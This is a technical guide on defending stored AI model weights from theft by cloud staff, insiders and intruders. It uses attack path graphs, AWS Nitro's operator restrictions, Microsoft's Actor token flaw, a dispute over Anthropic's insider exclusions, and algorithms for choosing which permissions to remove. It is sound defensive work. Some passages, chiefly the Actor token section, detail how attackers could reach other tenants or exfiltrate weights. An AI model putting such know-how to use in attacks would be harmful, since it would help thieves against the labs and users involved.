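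Some providers give customers logs of what provider staff did with customer data. These logs can expose misuse and may discourage it, but they don't remove the staff's access, so its edge stays in the graph. They also record only actions taken through tools that write to them.

**Keys held outside the cloud.** A lab can keep its main key on its own equipment or with another company. The cloud's key-management service must then send a request to that outside system whenever it needs a data key decrypted. The lab sees each request and can refuse them all, which stops the provider from decrypting stored checkpoints on its own. But when the lab allows a request, Amazon S3 receives the data key and decrypts the file on Amazon's machines. The outside system's administrators become new nodes in the graph, and if that system fails, training jobs can't load their checkpoints.

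Client-side encryption gives the weights no added protection from the host's operators if the program that decrypts them runs on a rented virtual machine.

### Amazon's design without operator access

The example lab relies on the Nitro System, the hardware and software under Amazon's modern virtual machines, to restrict host operators. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori writes that nobody at AWS can log in to one of these hosts or read a virtual machine's memory. Liguori says that operators do maintenance through a limited set of commands, none of which can reach customer data, and that there is no all-powerful account for emergencies.

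AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review this design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven claims and found that the design supported all of them. Besides the ban on logins, these include AWS's claims that it logs every use of the maintenance commands, that its staff cannot read encrypted disks attached to virtual machines, and that hosts run only software it has tested and signed. The reviewers judged that the worst a malicious operator could do would resemble a small hardware failure. Such an operator might interrupt a training run but couldn't take the weights.

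The review is good evidence of how AWS designed Nitro, but much weaker evidence about the system AWS built. Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read internal documents, but did no hands-on testing and didn't examine the code in depth. They say they cannot confirm that AWS built the system as designed. The review excluded the hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines on one host), the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security. It also gives no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chooses them or is forced to make them. An operator acting alone and AWS acting as a company are therefore separate nodes, and the review supports removing only the edge from the operator.

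None of the seven claims is about S3, where the lab keeps its checkpoints. AWS says that many of its core services prevent operators from accessing customer content, and gives as examples its key-management service, virtual machines, functions, managed Kubernetes and the messaging service Wickr. That list isn't complete, so the lab should ask AWS for a statement that names S3, and record the storage operators' edge as open until it has one. For managed Kubernetes, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) announces a further review, also commissioned by AWS, of how the design prevents this access.

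Some of the protection depends on the customer. Redford and Kuan note that customers can still choose unencrypted disks, which the claim about stored data doesn't cover. An engineer at the lab should check every disk that has held a checkpoint.

AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes ordinary physical security at its data centers. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data center floor, and they lose access when their work no longer requires it. They escort all visitors, and AWS logs physical access and routinely audits it. These measures limit who can physically reach a server, but they don't establish what someone who reached one could extract from it.

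### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from a machine's operator while a program is using it. Usually, the processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation, a statement of which software it has loaded. The lab's key system can check the attestation and release the checkpoint key only to a machine that runs approved software. The weights are then readable only in the protected memory.

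AWS also applies the term to Nitro as a whole, so an engineer should ask which protection a provider means. AWS's closest equivalent to the usual form is Nitro Enclaves. According to Liguori, an enclave shares no memory or processor cores with the customer's own virtual machine, and can prove which software it runs. This also protects the data from the customer's staff, so an administrator of the lab's inference server could no longer read the weights just by logging in.

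Anyone who can change the list of approved software can approve a program that copies the weights, so the graph should include an edge from that person to the checkpoint. It should also include one from anyone who can get a malicious change into an approved program. If the provider's own key-management service checks the attestation, the lab still has to trust that service.

A large model's weights sit mostly in the memory of GPUs and other accelerators, so protection that covers only the main processor leaves them exposed. The lab has to check whether the protection also covers the accelerators and the links between them. Hardware makers also tend to exclude some physical attacks from their guarantees. An attestation that the lab checks itself is stronger evidence than a provider's statement, but only for attacks that the hardware resists.

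### A fault in Microsoft's identity service

Cloud services often call one another to do a customer's work, and the calling service may have more access than the task needs. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) describes how one Microsoft service could open customer content held by another without showing that any user had asked for it. Such a service can act as any user. Kannan, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, reported that more than 200 engineers had dealt with over 1,000 cases of this inside Microsoft 365. Customers could not list these services, which were therefore hidden nodes in the attack path graph.

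Six days after that article appeared, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described a flaw in one such arrangement that could give an attacker access to almost any customer's tenant (*One Token to rule them all*, 2025). Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users. A service such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email system, could obtain one token and use it for 24 hours to act as any user in the tenant when calling another service. Entra ID didn't log the tokens it issued and couldn't revoke them, and Conditional Access didn't apply to them.

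The flaw was that an older interface for managing Entra ID didn't check which tenant a token came from. Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator. He thinks the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments were probably safe from an attacker in the public cloud, but he couldn't test them.

In an attack path graph, this is an edge from anyone with a Microsoft tenant to every user in almost every other tenant. It would have affected the example lab even though its weights are stored at Amazon. An attacker acting as a Global Administrator could have added an account to the lab's administrators group, signed in to AWS through Entra ID and followed the usual path to a checkpoint. No collector would have shown the edge, because none of the lab's settings was wrong. According to Mollema, no setting could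 have blocked the attack. The lab could only have limited what the attacker did next, for example by requiring a second approval that doesn't depend on Entra ID before anyone reads a checkpoint.

Guest accounts could have let an attacker move from one organization to the next, because a guest's record contained the identifier needed to act as that person in their home tenant. Mollema expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first an attacker would reach, since its consultants often have guest accounts in customers' tenants. He tested the individual steps only in tenants he was allowed to use.

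Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on July 17, 2025, three days after the report, and restricted the tokens further in August. Microsoft's official advisory, *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025), credits Mollema, classifies the flaw as improper authentication and confirms that customers didn't need to take any action. In September Microsoft raised the severity score from 9.0 to the maximum of 10.0 because it had wrongly rated the attack as hard to carry out. The advisory doesn't describe the mechanism, so the details above come from Mollema's account.

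The advisory also lists the flaw as not exploited. Mollema attributes this finding to Microsoft's internal telemetry, which customers can't inspect. Reading a tenant's directory through the flaw left no record in that tenant. Changes usually left a record that showed a Global Administrator's sign-in name beside the display name of a service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for that mismatch. The lab could use this search to look for changes, but not to rule out that someone had read its list of users and groups.

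The fix closed this edge, but the hidden node stays in the lab's graph. Mollema notes that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many of its services still use Actor tokens. The lab's entry should record the assumption that Microsoft's services check where a token comes from, and the date that assumption proved false.

### The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

In 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, a critic argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google regions, so copies of the weights were presumably in many ordinary data centers. The critic argued that a senior executive at a host could give an espionage team unrestricted physical access to the servers, and that a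 competent team could then extract the weights. If so, Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

The critic didn't think such a theft was likely, and put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. The critic objected that Anthropic had promised something in its policy that it couldn't deliver, but didn't call the company's choice especially reckless.

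Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights, and the argument was largely about who counted as an "insider". An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion covered the scenario because "insider" included people at partner companies. The critic had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader reading would raise the number of excluded people from between 50 and 100 to between 2,000 and 3,000.

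The employee then said they had meant people with *authorized* access to weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. On that reading, a data center worker who can touch a server but has no authorization is an attacker Anthropic had promised to stop. The employee had the impression that the company did stop such people, but added that the judgment wasn't theirs to make and that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

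Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer also replied that the company applied the same standard in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. The May 2025 report lists what Anthropic required of partners that host its models, including audit logs, penetration tests, protections against insiders and controls on approving access. It doesn't publish evidence from any individual partner.

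The two sides still disagreed about whether physical access is enough to get the weights. One participant said that standing near a server doesn't give access to its data, and cited Nitro and NCC Group's review. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference described protections that most data centers lacked. NCC Group's review can't settle this, because it excluded physical security. Neither side cited a test on a machine that holds Claude's weights.

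These definitions come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, so they show only what it promised in 2025. An auditor would have to check how the current policy treats a host's employees, both those with authorized access and those with only physical access. The two-party control that Anthropic still described in July 2026 doesn't settle this, because it governs people who request access and would not stop someone who took data directly from a host.

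An attack path graph can include the cloud provider's staff without settling who counts as an insider. The example lab draws one node for AWS staff who might have authorized access and another for people with physical access to the servers, because different controls apply to each group. If the lab also served its model from a second cloud, it would need a second set of hidden nodes, and a thief could target whichever provider was easier to get past.

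## Counting who can reach the weights

The example lab can count its own people and software that can reach its weights, but not the provider staff who might. The count includes every principal with at least one path to the weights. Six principals at the lab hold both read and decrypt permission directly. Another 64 can take control of one of those six, for a total of 70.

SpecterOps calls this kind of measure exposure. Its *BloodHound Glossary* expresses it both as the number of principals with a path to a privileged asset and as their share of all principals in the environment.

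Kohler (2022), in *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management*, uses a hypothetical case to show how far the count can exceed the number of direct grants. A help-desk worker called Riley creates a server, which later becomes one of the machines that run Active Directory. Riley still owns it, so Riley has a path to control of the domain. The rest of the help desk and the system administrators can reset Riley's password, so they have a path too. Riley has also installed software on every workstation, using a script that logged in with Riley's account. Anyone who controls a workstation may therefore be able to act as Riley, which gives most of the company a path. If one of the lab's storage administrators did the same, the count could rise from 70 to nearly everyone who works there, without any change to the permissions on the bucket or the key.

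### Running the search

R is again the set of readers, D the set of principals that can decrypt, and B(X) every node with a path to a member of X. Let P be the people and software identities that the lab has decided to count, and let vertical bars mean "the number of members". With server-side encryption under the lab's own AWS key:

count = |P ∩ B(R ∩ D)|

With client-side encryption:

count = |P ∩ B(R) ∩ B(D)|

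The engineer computes the first of these in four steps:

1. Give each person a node, with an edge to every account they own.
2. Start from the principals that hold both permissions, which at the lab are the six.
3. Follow traversable edges backwards, layer by layer, until a layer adds nothing.
4. Discard whatever isn't in P, such as groups, functions and machines, and count the rest.

For client-side encryption, the engineer searches separately from the 14 readers and the nine principals that can decrypt, and keeps the overlap.

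The edges in step 1 run only from people to accounts, because a thief who steals one account doesn't control its owner. These edges matter most with client-side encryption. Suppose someone has one account that leads to a reader and another that leads to a principal with decrypt permission. Neither account leads to both, but the person could download a file with one and decrypt it with the other. An engineer who intersects the set of accounts that lead to readers with the set that lead to decrypt permission before matching accounts to people will miss that person.

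Other copies of the weights, such as backups and copies in inference servers' memory, need their own starting sets. The count for the model is the size of the union of all the results, since adding the separate counts would include many people several times. At the example lab, the searches from the other copies find nobody new.

A backward search can't represent a step that needs two accounts, such as an elevation request and its approval. The engineer can first run the search as though either account were enough, which may list too many people but won't leave anyone out. The engineer then searches forward from each person on the list, starting with what that person controls and adding whatever they could take over next. This search adds the result of a two-account step only when both accounts are already in the set. If it stops before reaching the weights, the person needs someone else's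 help. For 70 people and a graph with 10.5 million edges, the size of SpecterOps' published run, the forward searches take at most about 735 million edge checks.

SpecterOps also recommends tracking the total number of attack paths to critical assets, but that number is harder to interpret. If the lab added a second reporting function that the same data engineer could edit, it would add paths to the weights without increasing the number of people who could use those paths.

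### Whom to count

People and software need separate totals. SpecterOps cites industry estimates of about 20 software identities for each human one, so a company with 500 employees would have about 10,500 identities. If every employee could reach the weights and no software could, less than 5% of identities would have a path to them.

This count includes each person once, however many accounts they have. SpecterOps's BloodHound calculates exposure separately for each environment, such as an Active Directory domain or an Azure tenant, so an employee with an account in each can appear in both results. The lab's two storage administrators have four accounts between them in Active Directory and Entra ID, but they count as two people here.

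When only people use a role, the lab counts those people and not the role, so it leaves out the AWS administrator role. It counts the training role because jobs run under it when nobody is logged in, and malicious code in a job could use it. The lab also counts the owners of laptops instead of the laptops. BloodHound treats computers in Active Directory as principals, so its totals will be higher than the lab's for the same graph.

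The total should include people whose only path needs an approver, but the lab should also report their number separately. If a path depends on an unresolved condition, the lab should give the count as a range. It should list outsiders separately by type, since it seldom knows how many there are.

### The example lab's total

| Route | People added | Service or emergency identities added | Running total |
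|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | 2 storage administrators | 4 roles (training, evaluation, inference, backup) | 6 |
| Training jobs | 40 researchers | None | 46 |
| Release pipeline | 10 engineers | 1 deploy role | 57 |
| On-premises directory | 3 directory administrators | 1 synchronization account | 61 |
| Temporary and emergency access | 7 platform administrators | 2 emergency accounts | 70 |
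| Total | 62 | 8 | 70 |

Each row shows only the people its route adds to the rows above it. Twenty-five engineers can use the release pipeline, but 15 of them are also researchers. Twelve people can become platform administrators, but five of them are pipeline engineers. Adding up the groups without comparing names would give 82 people instead of 62. The data engineer is one of the 15 people in both the research and pipeline groups, so they have three routes to a checkpoint: the reporting function, a training job and the pipeline.

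The seven platform administrators in the table can reach the weights only if another of the 12 approves their request. They can't bypass this approval by opening a safe, because the lab gives the key and the PIN for each emergency account to different people. That leaves 55 people who can get a checkpoint without anyone's approval.

Three more service roles can read the bucket and may be able to decrypt, depending on who can set a particular tag. If the condition can be met, the search starts from nine principals instead of six and may find new people who control the added roles, so the total could rise by more than three. At the lab, only researchers already in the count can run code under those roles, so the total rises by at most three and the range is 70 to 73.

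The lab can therefore report that 62 people can reach the weights, seven of whom need an approver, along with 8 to 11 service or emergency identities. It can list provider staff and the maintainers of outside packages in the release job separately, with their numbers marked as unknown.

RAND's limits for SL3 allow no more than 20 people to make copies of the weights. Only two people at the lab have permission to do that, but 62 have a path to it.

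Each person who can reach the weights adds one to the count, however hard it is for them to do so. A storage administrator can download a checkpoint immediately, while a directory administrator must first take over a storage administrator's account without being noticed. The count also doesn't measure how likely someone is to try, how well they protect their account, or how much data they could copy before an alarm stopped them. Removing ten careful researchers would lower the count by ten, but it might prevent fewer thefts than securing the account of one administrator who reuses passwords.

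BloodHound's other main measure, impact, doesn't fill this gap. SpecterOps defines impact as the number of principals an attacker could compromise through a path. A model checkpoint isn't a principal, so stealing one would add nothing to the impact.

### What AWS Access Analyzer counts

AWS's Access Analyzer can provide part of this count. Its internal findings list the users and roles inside an organization that can access resources the customer has selected. AWS says the tool evaluates identity policies, resource policies, both kinds of organization policy and permission boundaries together. It says the analysis uses automated reasoning, the approach behind Zelkova, and is repeated every day. Each finding shows the permitted actions and any conditions on them.

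The customer chooses whether to analyze one account or the whole organization. An analyzer for one account considers only that account's users and roles, so it would miss the lab's backup role if that role is in another account. The management account can set up an analyzer for the whole organization. The lab should also select buckets by type instead of naming them individually, so that the analyzer includes new buckets automatically.

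When AWS announced the feature, it covered S3 buckets, DynamoDB database tables and relational database snapshots, but not virtual disk snapshots or encryption keys. AWS produces no internal findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles combined. An organization with 500 accounts would reach that limit at an average of 140 users and roles per account, which could happen if a lab created a role for every research project and never deleted the old ones.

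AWS's explanation of the findings uses "complex access paths" to mean access that comes from identity and resource policies in combination. It doesn't describe following a chain from one principal to another, or checking whether a principal that can read an encrypted file can also decrypt it. The lab can test for both using its own results. A count of 14 principals with read access to the checkpoint bucket would mean the analyzer isn't checking decryption, whereas six would probably mean it is. Either number would be one lower if the two storage administrators share a sign-on role, because the analyzer lists roles, not people. If the data engineer is missing from the findings, the analyzer isn't following the path through the reporting function.

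Unless that test gives a surprising result, the lab should use Access Analyzer to check the starting set of its own search. AWS calculates Access Analyzer's findings independently of the collector, so any disagreement between the findings and the starting set is worth investigating. The other 64 principals have to come from the attack path graph.

### Published figures and their limits

The figure security companies and journalists are most likely to repeat comes from SpecterOps. In a datasheet for its paid product, SpecterOps (2025) states that on average more than 70% of users in an Active Directory domain have at least one attack path to Tier Zero, its name for the accounts and systems that control everything else. In *From Access to Attack Paths*, a sponsored article, the company's chief technology officer says instead that 70% of *non-privileged* users have a path to any "high-value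 target", which can include a business-critical system, so the two figures cover different users and different targets (Atkinson, 2025).

Atkinson's article presents the figure alongside results from BloodHound Enterprise deployments, and neither document gives the number of organizations, the dates or the averaging method. Customers who pay for a tool that finds attack paths may have more attack paths than other companies, or may just be more worried about them. The figure is plausible, since Dunagan and colleagues found something similar inside one very large organization in 2009, but it isn't a reliable estimate for companies in general.

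"SpecterOps's 70%" could refer to users or to environments, which makes the figure harder to trace. Cyber Defense Magazine's *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, also by Atkinson, lists the share of users with a path, then reports that 70% of sampled environments synchronized ordinary on-premises accounts that held top-level cloud roles. SpecterOps gives a similar figure for environments, from a 2024 analysis.

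The magazine article also says that an average domain or tenant contains 130,000 identities and resources. That total includes servers, storage volumes and printers, so a reader can't use it to work out how many people make up 70% of users.

Atkinson concludes that an attacker who phishes a random user has a 70% chance of taking over the whole enterprise. That figure holds only if every step of every path works. If a typical path had five steps and each succeeded 90% of the time, the path would work about 59% of the time. The attacker's chance would then be 59% of 70%, or about 41%, unless they had another path to try.

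The choice of target also changes the result. Davis (2025), in *Getting Started with BHE*, tells customers that their findings will be accurate only if they define Tier Zero accurately. Companies also count different kinds of route. The security vendor Zero Networks reports that 12.2% of enterprise environments have at least one direct administrative route from a user to a server, while Atkinson reports that every BloodHound Enterprise deployment had at least one path from a non-privileged identity to critical resources. Both figures can be right because SpecterOps also counts paths with many steps.

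None of these figures measures access to model weights. At the example lab, 52 of the 62 people counted can reach a checkpoint without controlling the directory or the cloud tenant, so removing every path to Tier Zero would still leave most of them with access.

### How many employees an exclusion covers

AI developers have said more about the rules for staff access than about how many people have it. About a week before Anthropic activated its security standard in May 2025, for example, it changed the policy so that the standard no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called these employees "sophisticated insiders" but did not say how many there were. It described the change as minor.

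An AI safety researcher publicly asked how many employees that was. Anthropic had not explained the phrase, and the researcher guessed that it might cover anyone who could work with the weights without going through a restricted interface that the company trusted. If so, it could include a large share of the technical staff. The researcher also doubted that Anthropic could stop organized criminals without stopping these insiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Another objection was that the change made it less useful for employees to judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves.

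Anthropic justified the change by the danger from theft, not the number of people. It argued that stolen weights add little to the risk of amateurs building weapons with a model's help, and that the risks from models able to do a junior researcher's work don't depend on theft. The researcher replied that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and then spread it widely, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The researcher did not claim to know that the number of people was large, and considered most other companies' security commitments worse.

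In the later dispute about compute providers, an outside critic estimated that 50 to 100 of Anthropic's own staff could reach the weights.

In the example lab, the number of people the exclusion covers depends on its wording. If it covered only people with permission to read and decrypt checkpoints, it would apply to two. If it covered everyone who can run code on machines that load the weights, the 40 researchers would bring the number to at least 42. If it covered everyone with a path to those permissions, it would apply to all 62. A developer that published its number would also have to publish its counting rule, or outsiders couldn't tell which group it had counted.

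## Choosing which permissions to remove first

The example lab wants fewer than 70 principals to be able to reach its weights. Removing a permission takes time and may stop someone from doing their job, so the lab needs to find the few changes that cut off the most principals.

### Choke points and overlapping routes

A choke point is an edge that many attack paths pass through. BloodHound's paid edition ranks edges by a choke-point score. SpecterOps hasn't published the full method, but Ngo summarizes it from the company's patent. For an edge from *u* to *v*, where *v* leads to the target, the score is the number of nodes that can reach *u*. Counting only the people and software identities in P, with B as before, this is:

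score(u → v) = |P ∩ B({u})|

Two edges at the lab have high scores. One runs from the queue of training jobs to the training role, and 40 researchers can reach the queue. The other runs from the deploy role to the inference service, and 25 engineers and the deploy role itself can use it. (Platform administrators could give themselves either kind of access. The lab leaves them out of both scores because neither change would stop them.)

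| Change | Choke-point score | Principals removed | Principals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop user code from running under the training role | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| Take away the deploy role's control of the inference service | 26 | 6 | 64 |
| Both | – | 46 | 24 |

Closing the training route removes 25 principals instead of 40 because the other 15 researchers can still use the release pipeline. Closing the release route removes only six principals, five engineers and the deploy role, because the same 15 researchers can still run training jobs and five other engineers can become platform administrators. Closing both routes removes 46 of the 51 principals who can use at least one of them (40 + 26 − 15), leaving only the five engineers who can become platform administrators.

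A score is therefore only an upper limit on what removing one edge can achieve. The engineer finds the actual reduction by deleting the edge, repeating the backward search and comparing the counts. The result depends on what the lab has already changed. Closing the release route removes six principals today but would remove 21 once the training route is closed, so an engineer who tests changes one at a time might wrongly dismiss it. Testing edges in pairs helps catch such cases, and 100 candidate edges make only 4,950 pairs.

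Of the 24 principals left, 17 are people, which is below the 20 whom RAND would let copy weights at SL3.

These figures hold only if the lab has already moved the reporting function to a role that can't read checkpoints. That fix alone doesn't reduce the number of principals with a route to the weights, because the data engineer has two other routes, but without it the two larger changes would leave 25 principals with one. The figures also hold only if researchers can't meet the tag condition on the three additional service roles. If they can, anyone who runs code under those roles keeps a route to the weights.

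### Minimum cuts and sparsest cuts

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the chosen starting points to the target. The minimum cut is the one with the fewest edges. If some edges are harder to remove than others, the engineer can give them higher weights, and the minimum cut is then the one with the lowest total weight. Programs can find it quickly even in large graphs. If a permission has to stay, the engineer can give its edge a very high weight, which keeps it out of the minimum cut unless every cut includes it.

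A minimum cut closes every path, so it is little help to a team that can make five changes when the cut needs eight. It also requires a target. An organization that wants to limit how far an intruder can spread from any stolen laptop can look for a sparsest cut instead, which minimizes

cost of the removed edges / number of pairs of nodes separated

For example, if each edge has a weight of 1, removing two edges to separate 10 pairs gives 0.2 per pair. Removing ten edges to separate 1,000 pairs gives 0.01 per pair, which is much better.

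### Heat-ray's proposals and the administrators' refusals

Dunagan and colleagues used sparsest cut in Heat-ray because they wanted to protect ordinary desktops as well as important servers. Their data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 at one organization and included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups. About 4.5 million edges connected them, of which 3.7 million were group memberships.

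Finding the exact sparsest cut in such a graph would take too long, so Heat-ray samples up to 1,000 nodes, traces shortest paths to and from each, and counts how many of those paths cross each edge. It uses this count as the benefit of removing the edge. Calculating the counts for the whole graph took just under a minute.

The cost of removing an edge is harder to determine, because only the people who run the network know which permissions others need. Heat-ray learns it from their answers. In each round it presents 900 proposals, some for single edges and some for all the edges into or out of one node. An administrator can accept a proposal, refuse it or give no opinion. Heat-ray interprets the answers as follows:

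- accepted: benefit > cost
- refused: benefit < cost

Heat-ray then fits a cost formula that agrees with as many answers as possible. The formula uses 12 numbers for each edge, which count the accounts, groups and machines connected to either end. Heat-ray applies the new costs to every edge before the next round, so one refusal also makes similar proposals less likely. In the test, the fitted formula assigned a higher cost to taking rights from individual people than to restricting logins or removing a group's administrator rights.

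The researchers measured the result by sampling 1,000 machines and counting how many could start an attack that reached more than 1,000 others. They also tried simple rules that required no optimization:

| Changes made to the graph | Machines, out of 1,000, that could start a large attack |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large, powerful groups | About 500 |
| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine each | About 780 |
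| Both rules | About 240 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The paper reports the fall from 981 to 41 as a 96% reduction. More than half of that reduction came in the first round, from 78 accepted changes. Nine removed administrator rights from very large groups, and 69 changed scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. Learning mattered most after these obvious changes. A version of Heat-ray that gave every edge the same cost did almost as well in the first two rounds, but over the next six it left an average of 21% more machines able to start a large attack.

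The 96% reduction was calculated on the graph, assuming that the organization made every accepted change. The researchers reviewed the 9,000 proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed with the organization's administrators, and accepted 1,745. This took less than three hours, including up to half an hour of computing, so they spent about a second on each proposal, which is enough to apply a guideline but not to ask the people affected. A lab will probably have to refuse some changes that looked acceptable at this stage, so its reduction will be smaller.

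### Blocking a limited number of edges

In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) at the University of Adelaide study how a defender should choose a fixed number of edges to block, such as ten. They assume that an attacker starts from a random account and takes the shortest path to the domain administrator. Each step has a 5% chance of failing, so a path of *x* steps succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>x</sup>. Blocking edges can close paths or force the attacker onto longer ones.

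The obvious greedy method repeatedly blocks whichever single edge helps most. The paper gives a small example where this fails. Three accounts lead to the same node, which leads to the administrator through either of two other nodes. The defender can block two edges but can't block the last step to the administrator. Blocking only one of the two onward routes achieves nothing, because the attacker takes the other. The greedy method therefore cuts off two of the accounts and leaves the third with a path, when blocking both onward routes would have stopped all three. The 15 people at the example lab with both training and pipeline access present the same problem.

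Checking every combination isn't practical, since there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten edges from 1,000. Guo and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard even when attack paths are short. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, the computing time of any exact method rises more steeply with the size of the graph as the budget grows.

Choosing which permissions to remove is easier in Active Directory graphs than in the general case because they often resemble trees. Companies tend to organize accounts by department, and most nodes offer an attacker only one useful route. In an exact tree, where no node has alternative routes to the target, the greedy method is optimal. Real graphs have exceptions, such as someone in human resources who can use a marketing computer, but an algorithm can concentrate on the places where routes divide.

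*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) describes a fast method for choosing which edges to block. When several edges form a chain without branches, the defender needs to block at most one of them, and the best choice is the removable edge closest to the end of the chain. The program can therefore treat each chain as one decision, so its size depends on the number of chains rather than the number of nodes.

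They tested it on artificial graphs, the largest with 12,001 nodes and 45,780 edges. With five blocks, the best possible plan left the attacker a 37.3% chance of success, and the greedy plan left 37.6%. With ten, the best plan reduced the chance to 11.7%, but the greedy plan stayed at 37.6%. The fast method found the best ten blocks in 0.03 seconds.

These tests show that the method works on graphs with few branches, but a real company's graph may have more. The largest test graph had fewer than four edges per node, whereas Heat-ray's real graph had about 13. The researchers also chose the failure rates and decided at random which edges the defender could block. An engineer at the lab can check their own graph by discarding every node that can't reach the weights, then counting how many of the remaining nodes have more than one outgoing edge. If few do, computing an exact answer may be practical.

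### Asking administrators about whole paths

All of these blocking methods require the company to specify in advance which permissions it can remove. Researchers at Adelaide later collected this information during the process, as Heat-ray did, while trying to ask as few questions as possible. One of their models presented an administrator with one edge at a time to keep or remove. A cautious administrator could keep so many edges that an attack path remained.

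Ngo instead presents a whole path and asks the administrator to choose one edge on it to remove. The program then picks another path, taking the earlier answers into account, until no path remains or it reaches a limit on questions. Ngo tested this with simulated administrators. Each edge had a confidence score for how safely the company could remove it, and the chance of choosing edge *e* on path *p* was:

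confidence in *e* / total confidence in all edges on *p*

Ngo's best method needed an average of 3.6 to 4.6 questions on nine artificial graphs of up to 10,070 nodes. Ngo also used a real organization's Active Directory graph, with 125,444 nodes and about 1.2 million edges. The minimum cut of this graph was eight edges, but the methods tested needed an average of 18 to 19 questions, with a limit of 30. The simulated administrators often removed edges outside the minimum cut, which left other paths open. Each question was short because the paths had about three edges.

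With ten questions allowed on the three largest artificial graphs, asking about paths closed every route in at least 459 of 512 trials, compared with at most 144 when asking about single edges. However, the path method has a built-in advantage because its administrator must always remove something. A real administrator may need every permission on a path, and the program would have to accept that answer.

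Another of Ngo's models applies each answer to other permissions with similar features. If an administrator removes a permission that gives full control over an important object, the program infers that they would also remove the same kind of permission from an inactive account, because inactivity adds to the risk. This could greatly reduce the number of questions in a large network, but it could also remove permissions that are needed. For example, the example lab needs its two emergency accounts to be powerful and almost always inactive, so the program could wrongly remove their permissions.

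### Permissions that have to stay

The lab can't remove every edge on its list, because evaluation jobs have to load the model and somebody has to release new versions of the inference program. Where a permission has to stay, the lab can add an approval step, isolate the access or monitor it.

Requiring approval suits the release pipeline because the lab can add this rule without finding another way to deploy its software. Of the 62 people in the count, 55 can currently get a checkpoint without anyone's approval. The other seven can get one only as platform administrators, which requires another administrator's approval. If every release needed a second engineer's approval and nobody could bypass the rule, the count would stay the same, but the number of people who can get a checkpoint without approval would fall from 55 to 45. The ten who would newly need approval are the pipeline engineers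 who aren't researchers. Five of them have no other route, and the other five have only the platform administrator route, which already requires approval.

Isolation lets the work continue without giving people control of a powerful identity. For training, the lab could use a loading service that keeps researchers' code away from the weights. Dunagan and colleagues found easier forms of isolation for company networks. A maintenance script can create a temporary local account on each machine, do its work there and delete the account, instead of logging in to every machine with one powerful account. An intruder on one machine then can't steal an identity that controls the rest. Converting one existing script took fewer than 20 lines of new code. Dunagan and colleagues also proposed that administrators keep their powerful accounts but log in to them only from a few secure machines.

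Monitoring is the weakest substitute because it leaves the edge in place. Guo and colleagues count monitoring as blocking an edge, which is reasonable if someone can stop the intruder before the next step. That assumption is too optimistic for the last edge before the weights, where a thief could finish copying a checkpoint within minutes. Monitoring is more useful earlier on a path, and a defender can vary where it happens. In their largest test, choosing the ten blocked edges at random from a well-designed set of plans cut the attacker's chance of success from 11.7% to about 2.3%, even though the attacker knew how likely each edge was to be blocked. A lab can't grant and revoke permissions at random every day, but it can change which role sessions its security team reviews.

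## Keeping the graph current

The example lab would cut the number of principals who can reach its weights from 70 to 24 by closing its training and release routes. An engineer could raise that number to 64 the next morning by letting researchers' code run under the training role again to rescue a failed job. The lab wouldn't find out until it next updated its graph, because a graph shows only the settings as they were when the collector read them.

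### Three ways to regenerate the graph

The lab can rebuild the whole graph on a schedule, update it whenever a setting changes, or check a change before anyone makes it.

| | Scheduled rebuild | Event-driven update | Check before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Every current setting | The provider's log or feed of changes | The proposed change and the latest graph |
| Delay | Up to the interval between runs, plus the run itself | Minutes, if the event arrives | None, because the change doesn't exist yet |
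| Main cost | Rereading settings that haven't changed | Writing and maintaining code for each kind of event | Engineers' waiting time |
| Typical failure | Partial collection | Lost or disordered events | Changes made outside the code |

Rebuilding the graph on a schedule is the simplest way to keep it current, and an error in one graph doesn't carry over to the next. AWSHound needs only about 15 minutes of processing for a large organization, so several runs a day are practical. The danger is that a run can finish with data missing. AWSHound logs the accounts it skips, but Azure can give no warning. A query across a list of subscriptions in Azure Resource Graph, Azure's inventory service, covers only those the caller may read, and according to Microsoft, the response doesn't indicate that it might be partial. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice also says that Azure's command-line tools pass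 only the first 1,000 subscriptions to Resource Graph. An engineer should therefore compare the subscriptions in each result with a separate list.

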